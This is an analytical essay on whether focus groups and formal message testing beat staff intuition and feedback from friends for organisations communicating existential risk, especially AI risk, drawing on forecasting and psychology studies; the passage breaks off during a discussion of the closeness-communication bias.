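# Audience research for existential risk communication: do focus groups and message testing beat intuition and informal feedback?

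## Audience research and how existential risk organisations use it

Existential risks are threats that could permanently destroy humanity's future or drastically shrink it, as the hosts define them in the Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Charities, think tanks and campaign groups try to warn the public and governments about these threats, but most of the people they address have never studied any of them. Audience research is the study of how those people understand and react to the groups' messages. Its most practical part is message testing, which is any systematic check of a message on members of its intended audience before the group uses it widely.

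### Why these risks are hard to explain

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* (2024) lists the standard reasons why risk of any kind is hard to talk about, mostly from research on health and environmental hazards. It was posted on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. People find risk intangible, want definite answers, and tend to think that harm will fall on somebody else. They also overestimate dangers they can easily remember. Nobody remembers an extinction, so this habit probably leads people to underestimate existential risk.

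Some obstacles are particular to extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and see nothing about their own lives in a story about everyone dying. Subjects other than AI have the same problem. Schoch-Spana and colleagues, in *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases* (2019), used expert interviews and cases from climate change, nuclear winter and bioterrorism to work out how to talk about global biological catastrophes.

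Audience research can also show which words and images people use to talk about AI. *UK Compass*, a study of British attitudes to AI by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, compared the public's metaphors with those of politicians and other elites. Ordinary people talked about brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while elites most often talked about a journey or a path forward, an image that made up 2.3% of the public's talk. Where people lack a shared vocabulary, they borrow one from films. Participants in the sessions behind Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the script they heard had mentioned Hollywood.

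Finally, existential risk organisations get very little feedback on whether their communication works. A shop can watch its sales after changing its advertising, but a group that warns of extinction has no comparable measure, because if the catastrophe never comes, nobody can tell whether the warning helped. The feedback that does arrive is skewed. *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* describes how the Netherlands-based organisation looked for harmful side effects of publishing on the subject. It read the responses on social media, found no significant sign of harm, and took advice from people at leading existential risk organisations. That is more checking than many groups do, but the responses came from people who cared enough to comment and the advice came from insiders, so neither covers readers who got confused and stopped reading.

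### Understanding, persuasion and action

A message can succeed or fail separately at being understood, changing what people think, and getting them to act. The first, legibility, means that a person outside the field takes from the message the meaning its author intended. It is easy to measure one of these and assume the result applies to all three.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Polling found that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* then examined the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other things mattered more, especially climate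 change. People who gave this reason understood that the statement was about priorities but were not persuaded by it.

Conversely, a reader might agree while picturing an army of robots, which the signatories never meant. If the question offers only "agree" and "disagree", that answer would look like a success. The 59% figure also doesn't measure whether people would act, since agreeing with a survey item takes no effort.

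Climate campaigners have run into both gaps. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes years spent on better graphs and on the scientific consensus, in the hope that people who understood the facts would put pressure on governments. That is one practitioner's recollection, but there is firmer evidence on the step from opinion to action. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reports an experiment in which 13,544 Americans saw one of ten well-known climate messages or none. Most of the messages shifted attitudes slightly, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none reliably raised donations.

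Something similar seems to hold for AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives results from a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. Respondents in many surveys mention job loss first among AI harms, but it scored only 58 on the trial's index of willingness to act, against 100 for environmental harms. A campaigner who relied only on polls about worry would have chosen the theme that was less effective at getting people to act, at least in Britain.

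People who work on AI safety messages conflate these questions. In *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?*, Kyriacos (2023) listed five things worth testing: attention, memory, liking, the associations a message calls up, and persuasion. Kyriacos included getting people to act under persuasion and did not list comprehension.

### Ways of checking a message

The quickest check is staff judgement, where whoever drafts the message rereads it and perhaps asks a colleague. In informal proxy-testing, staff try the message on colleagues, friends or relatives who stand in for the intended audience. Both methods take minutes, and both rely on the reactions of whoever is available.

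Interviews and focus groups collect feedback from strangers. A focus group is a moderated discussion among a few recruited people, which researchers use to learn how they understand and talk about a topic. In a read-aloud interview, one person reads the draft aloud so that the interviewer can hear where they have trouble. *Best practices for risk communication* describes a thorough way to use such conversations, the "mental models" approach from a 2001 book by Morgan and colleagues. Researchers first map what experts know about a hazard. They then hold open-ended interviews with members of the audience and compare their beliefs with the experts' map. Next, they give a questionnaire to a larger sample to find out how common each misunderstanding is. They write the message only after that, and keep testing and revising it until people understand it.

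In rating and ranking surveys, hundreds or thousands of people score messages or put them in order. These surveys trade depth for a larger sample, and they usually measure perceived effectiveness, meaning how persuasive people say a message is. If most respondents say that a video on AI risk raised their concern, it may have, but people are bad at judging how their own views have changed, some want to be polite, and some were already worried and use the question to say so.

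Actual effectiveness is how much a message changes beliefs, attitudes or behaviour compared with not seeing it. The comparison is the hard part, since nobody can both see a message and not see it. A randomised experiment gets round this by dividing people by chance. Some see the message. The rest, the control group, see nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions, and nobody has to say whether the message changed them. The difference between the groups is the average treatment effect:

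average treatment effect = mean outcome among people shown the message − mean outcome in the control group

If 54% of people who saw a message want stricter rules for AI, compared with 50% of the control group, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points, even if most of those who saw the message would have called it convincing. Random assignment should give both groups similar shares of older people, worriers and keen news readers, and a frightening headline that week affects both groups alike. Small groups can still differ by chance, which is one reason experiments need many participants.

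The same experimental design can serve any of the three questions, because the outcome can be a comprehension quiz, an opinion or a signature on a petition. The experiment won't show why a message failed or which word confused people. A few interviews are better for that.

*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding appeal by Social Change Lab's director, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants for message experiments in the United States and Britain. Most of the project's $52,750 budget was six months' salary for a researcher. People who know how to do this work are scarce, and a small charity usually has none on staff.

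### What the organisations do in practice

The best evidence on current practice comes from a companion study to *Best practices for risk communication*, which appeared on the EA Forum in August 2024 with funding from the Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. The study draws on interviews with 31 representatives of organisations that work on existential risk in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Most of the organisations dealt mainly with AI, though the sample covered the full range of risks. Interviewees could comment on the final draft, and the study withholds details about them because the field is so small that readers might guess who they are.

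Planning was weak, and only a minority of organisations had a defined audience, some research into it, and measurable outcomes. Many others treated communication as a by-product of their real work and left it to staff with no training in it. When the author asked whom they were trying to reach, a large number answered with some version of "reasonably intelligent, reasonably well-educated adults", which is so broad that it gives a writer almost no guidance. Some guidance is still this broad. PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points*, a playbook for the campaign group's spokespeople, is meant for any audience "from a journalist to a neighbour".

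Organisations with vague aims generally had vague communication plans, but some with precise aims had also given communication little thought. A few interviewees blamed attitudes as well as money, saying that colleagues disliked strategic communication because it seemed opposed to truth-seeking.

Many organisations told the author that they would have liked to run focus groups, survey their audience or follow up afterwards, but lacked the time, money or staff. They relied instead on intuition or on friends and family, and many said they showed a text to a relative or a contact outside the field to see whether it made sense. The author called this a clever workaround but doubted that it could be as precise as a focus group, since it depends on staff knowing who fairly represents the real audience. Many staff came from effective altruism, and some had never worked anywhere else. Interviewees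 often spoke of being careful not to use up "weirdness points", a phrase that the author noted an outsider would not understand. It refers to the idea that listeners will tolerate only so much strangeness from one speaker.

The study is good evidence that informal checking was common in 2024. It is weaker evidence of how common, because the author reports "many" and "some" without counts, and because the interviews began with questions about each organisation's own practice, which the author thought might have steered people towards problems of quality. A smaller group of interviewees felt strongly that the real problem was too little communication about existential risk. More importantly, the author did not compare tested messages with untested ones, so the interviews neither support nor undermine the preference for focus groups over asking relatives, which comes from the risk communication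 literature.

### A Climate Outreach for AI?

The study's recommendations included an agency that would do audience research for many organisations. In June 2026 benrmatthews, an EA Forum user who has worked on climate communication for more than ten years, proposed a fuller version modelled on Climate Outreach, a British charity that advises hundreds of charities, governments and businesses a year. Climate Outreach's main project, Britain Talks Climate, began with a survey of 10,385 people and now sorts the public into seven groups by their values. The charity works out which messages appeal to each group and whom its members trust to deliver them. It gives the results away as a toolkit, with training.

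The author proposed doing the same for AI, starting cheaply by putting questions about AI to the existing seven groups. The main argument was that every part of this process already existed somewhere in AI safety, but no single body ran all of it. The author thought the largest gap was in training trusted people who are not AI experts, such as doctors and religious leaders, to talk to sceptical adults. The author based the main argument on a search of two maps of the field, one listing more than 340 organisations, and asked readers for corrections.

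Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights come closest to a counterexample. For *UK Compass*, they ran five focus groups and a survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. They sorted the public into six "mindsets" by attitude to AI, had respondents rate five policy messages moment by moment, and added strategic advice to the findings. This covers most of the research side of Climate Outreach's work, but the published study does not include a programme to train messengers. The survey dates from December 2025, six months before the proposal.

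Other groups do other parts of this work. Social Change Lab planned to follow its experiments with a workshop for more than 20 researchers, advocates and funders, and to advise at least two large advocacy organisations directly. The Seismic Foundation has helped test messages on 1,063 people. In Australia, Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), prepared for SafeAI.org.au, draws on repeated focus groups and national surveys between August 2025 and May 2026. Training is also available for people who make content about AI safety. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* announces a second round of a fellowship for them, from August to November 2026.

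Two newer projects aim to provide the shared toolkit. ARC's *How Do We Communicate AI Risk Better?* (2026) is a survey project meant to produce a practical guide for communicators. Safe to Say already publishes free advice on wording, based on other groups' studies and on AI models that play the part of the audience. Its *Who builds this — and why* says that AI governance has no shared messaging infrastructure, a conclusion that at least one other person has reached.

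Read strictly, the claim is true, because none of these groups combines research on the public, message tests, a free toolkit and training for trusted non-experts. But the proposal's broader picture of a field that is largely guessing was already becoming outdated. When Yanni Kyriacos also posted the 2023 question about message testing on LessWrong, the person who answered knew of only one study. By late 2026, at least half a dozen groups had done such work or begun it. They lack a shared place to put the results and someone to take them to the organisations that still rely on relatives for feedback. The climate movement has more than one body that does this. Climate Advocacy Lab's *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement* (2026) describes free training, research help and a library for over 5,000 people who work on climate in the United States.

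A harder objection is that the proposal's evidence doesn't show that Climate Outreach's work helped the public understand more or led them to act differently. The proposal cites how widely others have taken up that work, from local councils to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but wide use shows only that communicators find the toolkit helpful. The author expected only modest effects from an AI version. Some AI safety communicators doubt that they need one. In later comments, benrmatthews reported hearing from them that they know by instinct what will engage their audiences.

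## How well staff predict what outsiders will understand and believe

Researchers test communicators' instincts by asking people to predict how others will react to a message, then showing those others the message and comparing their reactions with the predictions. They have collected tens of thousands of predictions about persuasion, mostly from campaign staff, academics and the general public. There is much less research on predicting what others will understand, and the best-known experiments are more than 30 years old. None of this research used the staff of existential risk organisations, so applying it to them takes some judgement.

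### The curse of knowledge

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, a bias that Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) called the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* tested a common assumption in economics, that someone with extra information can reproduce the judgement of someone without it by ignoring that information. One group of students forecast companies' earnings from past records. Another group, who knew the actual earnings, had to guess those forecasts. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings, even though they stood to gain by ignoring them. When the informed students traded in a market, where people who made this mistake could lose money to people who didn't, the bias shrank by about half but did not disappear.

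A charity's office has no such market. If a writer overestimates what readers know, colleagues don't profit from noticing, and they mostly know the same things as the writer anyway.

Elizabeth Newton's experiment, from a 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford, more closely resembles writing for the public. Newton had people tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and predict whether a listener would recognise it. In the usual account of the results, tappers expected listeners to name about half of the songs, but listeners named only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. Listeners heard only the taps, without the tune that the tappers could hear in their heads.

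The experiment is often cited in marketing advice (Convertize's glossary entry, *Curse of Knowledge definition*, is typical), but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Tapping strips out nearly everything that makes a song recognisable, while even a bad paragraph about AI contains words that the reader knows. The gap between predicted and actual understanding is therefore unlikely to be as wide for prose as the experiment's 50% against 2.5%. Later work also suggests some caution about the size of the bias. In 2014 Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt ran seven large experiments based on another popular test, in which participants know that somebody has moved a girl's violin and must guess where she will look for it. They found a smaller effect than the original violin experiment had.

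The way the mistake happens probably does carry over to writing. The writer's mind fills in what the page leaves out, so the page looks complete. This is worst for ordinary words that a field has given a special meaning. Someone drafting a leaflet on AI risk would probably cut "stochastic gradient descent" but could easily leave in "alignment". The field uses that word for making an AI system's goals match what people want, but an outsider might think of car wheels. "Weirdness points", which staff used freely in the 2024 interviews, is a similar case.

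### The false consensus effect

The curse of knowledge concerns facts, but people also overestimate how many others share their opinions and tastes. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, after a 1977 paper by Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House. In its most famous experiment, the researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board with a slogan on it. Students who agreed thought that most of their fellow students would agree too, while students who refused thought that most would refuse. They couldn't both be right, since they were guessing about the same campus. Both groups also drew stronger conclusions about the character of people who chose differently from themselves. Anyone who has decided that the public ignores extinction because it is shallow may be making the same mistake.

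The basic pattern has held up well, appearing reliably across 115 tests that Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled in 1985. It is less clear whether it should be called "false". In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that a person's own reaction is real evidence about other people's. It is a sample of one, but someone with no other information is right to use it.

That defence works only if the person resembles the population in question. But most staff at existential risk organisations presumably took the job because arguments about extinction had moved them. If such an argument impresses everyone in the office, that is very weak evidence that it will persuade outsiders, since people it didn't move would have gone to work somewhere else.

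An organisation might instead hire people who resemble its audience and trust their instincts. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*. They expected climate sceptics to be the best judges of what would persuade other sceptics. From a sample of 1,350 news articles, they picked the 60 that people thought most likely to persuade a sceptic, and asked 795 Americans with a range of views to predict each article's effect. Then 1,000 sceptics read either one of the articles or something unrelated, about space exploration or education.

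The articles raised climate sceptics' concern by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 58th percentile. Climate advocates had predicted that the articles would change nothing, and sceptics had predicted that they would backfire and make fellow sceptics more doubtful. The sceptics were no better than anyone else at predicting how people like themselves would react. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that they may have been picturing the loudest members of their own side.

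The pessimists were partly right, because the articles had no overall effect on support for climate policies, intended behaviour or donations. But a group that relied on either side's predictions would have given up on an audience whose beliefs it could change. An existential risk organisation could make the same mistake, for example with people who think talk of AI catastrophe is industry hype.

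### Picking the more persuasive message

Instinct should work best in election politics, where people write persuasive messages for a living. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) ran a very large test of this in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They collected 172 short messages on 21 issues, including marijuana, student debt and border security. The messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and prominent politicians' social media accounts.

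Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a randomised experiment with 23,167 participants that tested how well each message worked. Some participants read messages on three issues, and a control group read none. This produced 67,215 observations of people's opinions, which the researchers used to estimate the effect of every message. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners to predict how well messages had worked and got 22,763 predictions, or about 15 each. They also asked 21,247 members of the public, who made 63,442 predictions, or about three each.

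Most of these practitioners were experienced. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 83% had worked in politics for more than six years and 65% for more than ten, and that 91% had helped to develop political messages. Most were Democrats (72%), and 11% were Republicans.

Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance. Someone guessing at random would pick the more persuasive of any two messages half the time. Members of the public expected messages to have much larger effects than they did, while practitioners mostly avoided this mistake. Once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. The same was true of highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on the issue. Nothing the researchers measured about the practitioners, including their experience and where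 they got their information, explained much about who was accurate.

People probably learn so little about the job's central task in ten years because they rarely find out whether they were right. A campaign can win or lose for many reasons other than its message. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, a blog post by a company that sells message testing, notes that only 53% of the practitioners in the study said they often used rigorous testing. But lack of feedback can't fully explain the result, since differences in practitioners' sources of information did not account for their accuracy either. Existential risk organisations get even less feedback than campaigns do, so there is little reason to expect their veterans to have learned more.

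The experiment could only roughly estimate each message's effect, because dividing 67,215 observations among 172 messages leaves fewer than 400 for each, even counting the control group. Where two messages have nearly the same true effect, the experiment will often rank them in the wrong order. Unless the analysis corrects for this, even a perfect forecaster would get a mediocre score. This noise moves everyone's score towards chance, but a very large advantage for experienced practitioners should still have been visible among 22,763 predictions.

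How much a poor choice matters in practice depends on how widely messages differ in their real effects. If all the messages on an issue work about equally well, it hardly matters that nobody can pick the best one. Other researchers have used a large archive of campaign advertising experiments to estimate these differences.

### Studies that are kinder to experts

In other studies, experts have clearly predicted better than the public. *Politicizing mask-wearing* (Dimant, Clemente and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict the results of an experiment from the Covid-19 pandemic, which tested seven pro-mask messages on 4,931 Americans. Some messages appealed to patriotism or protecting the community, others to scientific evidence or reviving the economy. Each forecaster made 56 predictions, covering every message's effect on Republicans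 and on Democrats for four outcomes: attitudes to masks, intentions to wear one, signing a pledge, and sharing the pledge online.

The original experiment found no evidence that any of the seven messages worked. All three groups of forecasters expected them to work, and were most optimistic about their effect on Democrats. Academics and practitioners were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than laypeople.

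It matters a good deal how Dimant and colleagues scored accuracy. For each prediction they took

squared error = (predicted effect − observed effect)²

with effects in standard deviations, and then averaged. Suppose that the true effect of every message is zero. A layperson who predicts 0.6 for all seven gets an average error of 0.36. An expert who predicts 0.2 for all seven gets 0.04, nine times better, and yet neither has any idea which message to use. The real gap was about this size: laypeople's average error exceeded academics' by 0.29 and practitioners' by 0.25. So the experts' advantage could come entirely from expecting less, which is also the one thing that practitioners did better than the public in the study of political messages.

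The forecasters showed little ability to rank the messages. When an individual forecaster predicted a larger effect, the observed effect did tend to be slightly larger, but the averaged forecasts had essentially no correlation with the 56 results (−0.03). This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks, because when no message works, the differences between the results are mostly noise, which nobody can predict.

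The forecasters were much better at the simpler task of estimating where Republicans and Democrats stood after reading a neutral baseline message, which they did before predicting any message's effect. The correlation between the average forecast and the truth was 0.82. That figure rests on only eight numbers, and it was well known in 2021 that Democrats viewed masks more favorably than Republicans did. Still, it fits the other evidence that people often judge an audience's existing views fairly well but are poor at predicting how a few sentences will change them.

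The best case for experienced staff comes from Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024). *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* found that both groups predicted the results of a very large American experiment better than the public did. The experiment, reported by Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tested 25 crowdsourced ways to make people less hostile to the other party and more committed to democracy. In the forecasting study, 1,181 people submitted 14,076 forecasts of 75 effects, one for each treatment on each of three outcomes.

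Academics correctly identified a larger share of the treatments that failed (higher specificity), while practitioners correctly identified a larger share of those that succeeded (higher sensitivity). A forecaster can become more sensitive just by predicting success more often. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that 23 of the 25 treatments in this experiment reduced hostility between parties, so someone who predicted success for all of them would have been right 92% of the time on that outcome.

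Chu and colleagues also found that practitioners were better than academics at picking out the treatments that worked best, which optimism can't explain. Communications teams need this ability to rank options. The treatments may have been easier to tell apart than pairs of short political messages, which would help to explain why practitioners showed some skill here and almost none in the election study.

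If the pattern holds, an organisation that can test a dozen messages would want people with practical experience to nominate them, because such people are less likely to reject a good one. A sceptical academic might be more useful to an organisation that can publish only one message and would suffer if it failed.

### Experts against the rule that nothing works

Predicting better than the public is a low bar if the public is wildly optimistic. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) instead compares scientists' predictions with crude rules. It uses five studies in which a total of 640 behavioural scientists had predicted experimental results. The crudest rule was to predict that no intervention has any effect.

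In the three studies of attempts to change everyday behaviour, this rule did significantly better than the scientists, who had expected far too much:

| Experiment | Average prediction | Measured average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 53 ways of encouraging gym members to exercise | 2.5 extra visits a week | 1 extra visit every six weeks |
| 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination | 4.5 extra vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 per 100 |
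| 126 trials by two American "nudge units" | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 percentage points |

The other two studies were less lopsided. In one, 213 economists predicted how hard people would work at a tedious key-pressing task under various incentives, after seeing the results for three levels of pay. A straight line drawn between the known results did at least as well as the economists, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the other, psychologists estimated the chance that published findings in their own field would replicate. Their average estimate was 54%, but about 32% replicated, and they would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

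In the nudge-unit study, scientists who had run more than five trials overestimated effects by less than novices did, but the difference could have been due to chance, and their predictions were still 2.2 percentage points too high. Bowen suggests that behavioural scientists are optimistic because they mostly read about successful experiments, which journals prefer to publish, and because they want their work to matter. Bowen also suggests that anyone who drafts messages will focus on the message when predicting its effect and forget the reader's job, mood and family, and everything else that will compete with it during the following month.

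*When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public* makes the same comparison for climate communication. In the study, 242 academics, 574 members of the public, 23 government officials and 23 climate communicators predicted the effects of 11 interventions on belief, policy support and an effortful green behaviour. The academics' predictions were generally more accurate than the public's, but no more accurate than assuming that the interventions had no effect. The climate communicators are the group in this literature most similar to the staff of an existential risk charity, but 23 people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

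The comparisons show that specialists expect messages to achieve more than they will, but not that they rank messages badly. An expert could overestimate every effect threefold and still put all the messages in the right order, while the rule that nothing works gives every message the same score and so is useless for choosing between them. Overestimates do matter for anyone planning a test, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A team that expects 4.98 points when the truth is 1.61 will need nearly ten times as many people as it planned for. If it recruits the smaller number, it may well conclude that a useful message has failed.

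The broadest collection of data is also the most favourable to forecasting. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts on all 100 projects that researchers posted on a prediction website between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated effects, but the average of many people's forecasts predicted the real effects quite well. A few individuals were consistently better than the rest.

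Averaging several colleagues' independent guesses might therefore be an easy way to improve on one person's hunch when the options are very different. It may not help when the options are similar, because the mask forecasts were averaged over more than a thousand people and still failed to identify which of seven similar messages worked better.

The evidence conflicts on whether expertise in the relevant field improves forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than others but that expertise in the field didn't help. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a separate project in which social scientists forecast changes in society, and reports that those who had published on the topic were more accurate. The results may differ simply because predicting a trend is a different task from predicting the effect of an intervention. Confidence was not associated with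 accuracy in the trend forecasts, and in the 100 projects DellaVigna and Vivalt studied, the more confident forecasters were less accurate. These findings give staff no reason to defer to their most confident colleague when they disagree about a slogan.

### Telling a clear draft from a confusing one

People who rely on staff judgement can reasonably object to most of this evidence because the studies compare finished messages that competent people had already written and edited. The studies show that professionals struggle to pick the most persuasive of several decent messages, but they don't show that staff can't tell a clear draft from an unintelligible one, which is a large part of what staff judgement is for.

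In one of the marijuana messages that Cosmos reprints, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that legalisation would increase demand and drug-related crime. In another, the Marijuana Policy Project argued that the money spent on arrests for simple possession could pay for testing rape kits or for mental health counselling. A reader might reject either message but would understand it. If the researchers had included a version with three undefined terms and the main point in the last line, the practitioners would surely have rated it lower, and their prediction scores would have gone up.

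People generally seem to be worse judges when the easy cases have already been removed. An admissions tutor may be very bad at ranking the final ten candidates and still have been right to reject the other 500. The forecasting results fit this explanation fairly well. People did worst with short messages on the same subject, and better when they compared more varied treatments or estimated what an audience already thought. The studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

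The reply is right that near-chance accuracy at picking winners is no reason to stop editing, or to send every draft to a panel of strangers. But it defends staff's judgement of what readers will understand, which the forecasting studies did not test and the older research gives grounds to doubt. A specialist can spot a tangled sentence as well as anyone, but the curse of knowledge makes it harder to judge whether a reader without the background will take from a tidy sentence what the writer meant. The students who knew the companies' earnings had a reason to set that knowledge aside and still couldn't fully do so. Telling staff to "imagine a beginner" is unlikely to work much better.

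None of these forecasting studies measured comprehension, so the size of the problem for existential risk messages is unknown. Staff could easily find out. Before showing a draft to anyone, they could write down how many readers out of ten they expect to explain its main claim correctly, and then ask ten strangers. If they expect nine and only four succeed, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a result that poor would occur less than once in 6,000 tests if the true rate were 90%. This test can reveal a serious misunderstanding in an afternoon, whereas differences in persuasion are usually a few percentage points and take hundreds or thousands of people to detect.

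## Friends and family as a test audience

Few organisations have ten strangers readily available to test a draft on. Many of the staff interviewed in 2024 instead showed their drafts to a relative or friend outside the field. That person can give their own reaction, which shows whether the text makes sense to them, or predict whether it would convince other people. The same conversation often covers both, but the two kinds of answer deserve very different amounts of trust.

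Even a friend who is typical of the public is a poor judge of which messages will persuade other people, since members of the public did barely better than chance at predicting this for political messages. The friend's own reaction to a message is better evidence. A handful of friends can't reveal a shift in opinion of a few percentage points, but they may well expose a misreading, because a misreading can affect a far larger share of readers.

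### The chance of catching a misreading

Suppose that a share p of readers would misread a phrase, and that the author shows it to n of them. Each reader gets past the phrase safely with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. Otherwise at least one reader trips:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 30% of the intended audience would misread a phrase, testing it on five of them has an 83% chance of revealing the problem. But if only 5% of the author's friends would misread it, testing it on five friends has just a 23% chance, and the author would need 35 friends to match the test on five audience members.

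| Share who would misread the phrase | 3 readers | 5 readers | 10 readers | 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

A clean result from five readers is therefore poor evidence that a draft has no faults. Even if 45% of such readers would misread a phrase, there is about a one in twenty chance that none of the five will. Friends are still a reasonable way to find faults, because a misreading is very informative. If a friend who has listened to the author for years misunderstands the main point, strangers will probably do worse.

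The formula assumes that whether one reader misreads the phrase is independent of whether another does. Friends often break this assumption. They may all have heard the author explain the idea at the same party, or they may read the draft together and go along with whoever speaks first. In the extreme case, where either all five would misread the phrase or none would, five friends are no more likely to reveal the problem than one, and the 83% falls to 30%.

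The author also has to notice the misreading. Nielsen and Landauer pointed out in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), a paper about software, that a test user must run into the problem and the experimenter must realise that it happened. If the author notices a share q of the misreadings, p in the formula becomes p × q. If the author misses half of them, the chance of finding the fault drops from 83% to 56% with five members of the audience, and from 23% to 12% with five friends.

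### Why friends miss faults that strangers find

People mostly befriend others like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of research and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work and even casual contact. Race and ethnicity divided people's networks most strongly, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one American survey it cites, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race. The similarity was stronger between people with several ties to each other, such as colleagues who are also friends. Such overlapping ties are probably common in a field as small as existential risk.

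Education may matter most for legibility, because it affects which words and forms of argument a reader already knows. Relevant, an American magazine, reported a poll in which 29% of voters with a degree said that all five of their closest friends had one, while 5% said that none did. Among voters without a degree, 7% said that all five had one and 31% said that none did. A graduate who shows a leaflet only to their closest friends may never show it to anyone who left school at 18.

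Politics affects how people interpret a phrase. A reader who distrusts government might take "international oversight of AI" to mean something its author never intended, and a left-leaning author may not know many such readers. YouGov's *Americans generally agree about politics with the people closest to them* reports an October 2025 survey in which 60% of liberals said they completely or mostly agreed with their friends about politics, and only 2% said they mostly or completely disagreed. The survey measured what people believed about their friends, which may overstate the agreement. PsyPost's *Cross-party friendships are shockingly rare in the United States, study suggests* notes that people often assume their friends share their views unless they hear otherwise.

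According to Washington Examiner's *Republicans more likely than Democrats to have close friends in other party* (2025), a poll found that 82% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats had at least one close friend in the other party. An author could therefore find a test reader with different politics, but would have to choose one deliberately, because the people closest to the author usually have similar views. On politics, extended family are better test readers than partners. In the YouGov survey, 72% of people with partners completely or mostly agreed with them about politics, compared with 29% for extended family.

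Even a friend with the right background may have heard the ideas before. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a pilot study in which 20 friends and relatives read four short texts on AI risk, partly to check that they were coherent, before 80 paid strangers read them. The acknowledgements thank friends and family for putting up with talk about AI risks "for months on end". A reader who has heard about the subject for months can't show whether a text makes sense to somebody who spends three minutes on it, the average time participants spent on the whole survey. The strangers' answers didn't show whether they had understood the texts either, because Wilson asked whether the text had changed their concern and their support for regulation, but not what it said.

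Writers sometimes even test an introduction on experts. On the EA Forum, a writer named Mike posted an article for "smart, skeptical people" who hadn't thought seriously about AI safety, and asked forum users what it got right or missed. These users were well placed to catch factual errors. But Mike warns that an AI might seek "more compute, energy, and raw materials", and hardly any of them would notice that "compute" is an odd noun to outsiders.

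### Kindness and help from the author

Test readers also want to be nice, a tendency researchers call courtesy bias. Nicola Dell and colleagues measured a form of it in *"Yours is Better!"* (2012), using 450 interviews in Bangalore. People compared two pieces of technology and were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. The bias could be larger among friends, because they have a friendship to protect and these interviewees did not, or smaller, because some friends feel freer to be blunt.

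Wilson suspected that some friends had listened only out of politeness. The pilot's main result, that 79% of readers became more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, included the 20 friends and relatives, but they can't have changed it much. Even if all 20 reported more concern, so did at least 59 of the 80 strangers, or 74%. In a test with five friends and no strangers, politeness could account for the whole result.

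A friend may also honestly believe they have understood when they haven't. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) had 24 married couples play a game, two couples at a time. One person read out ten ambiguous phrases, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four listed meanings for each. The speaker's spouse and the two strangers picked the meaning they thought the speaker intended.

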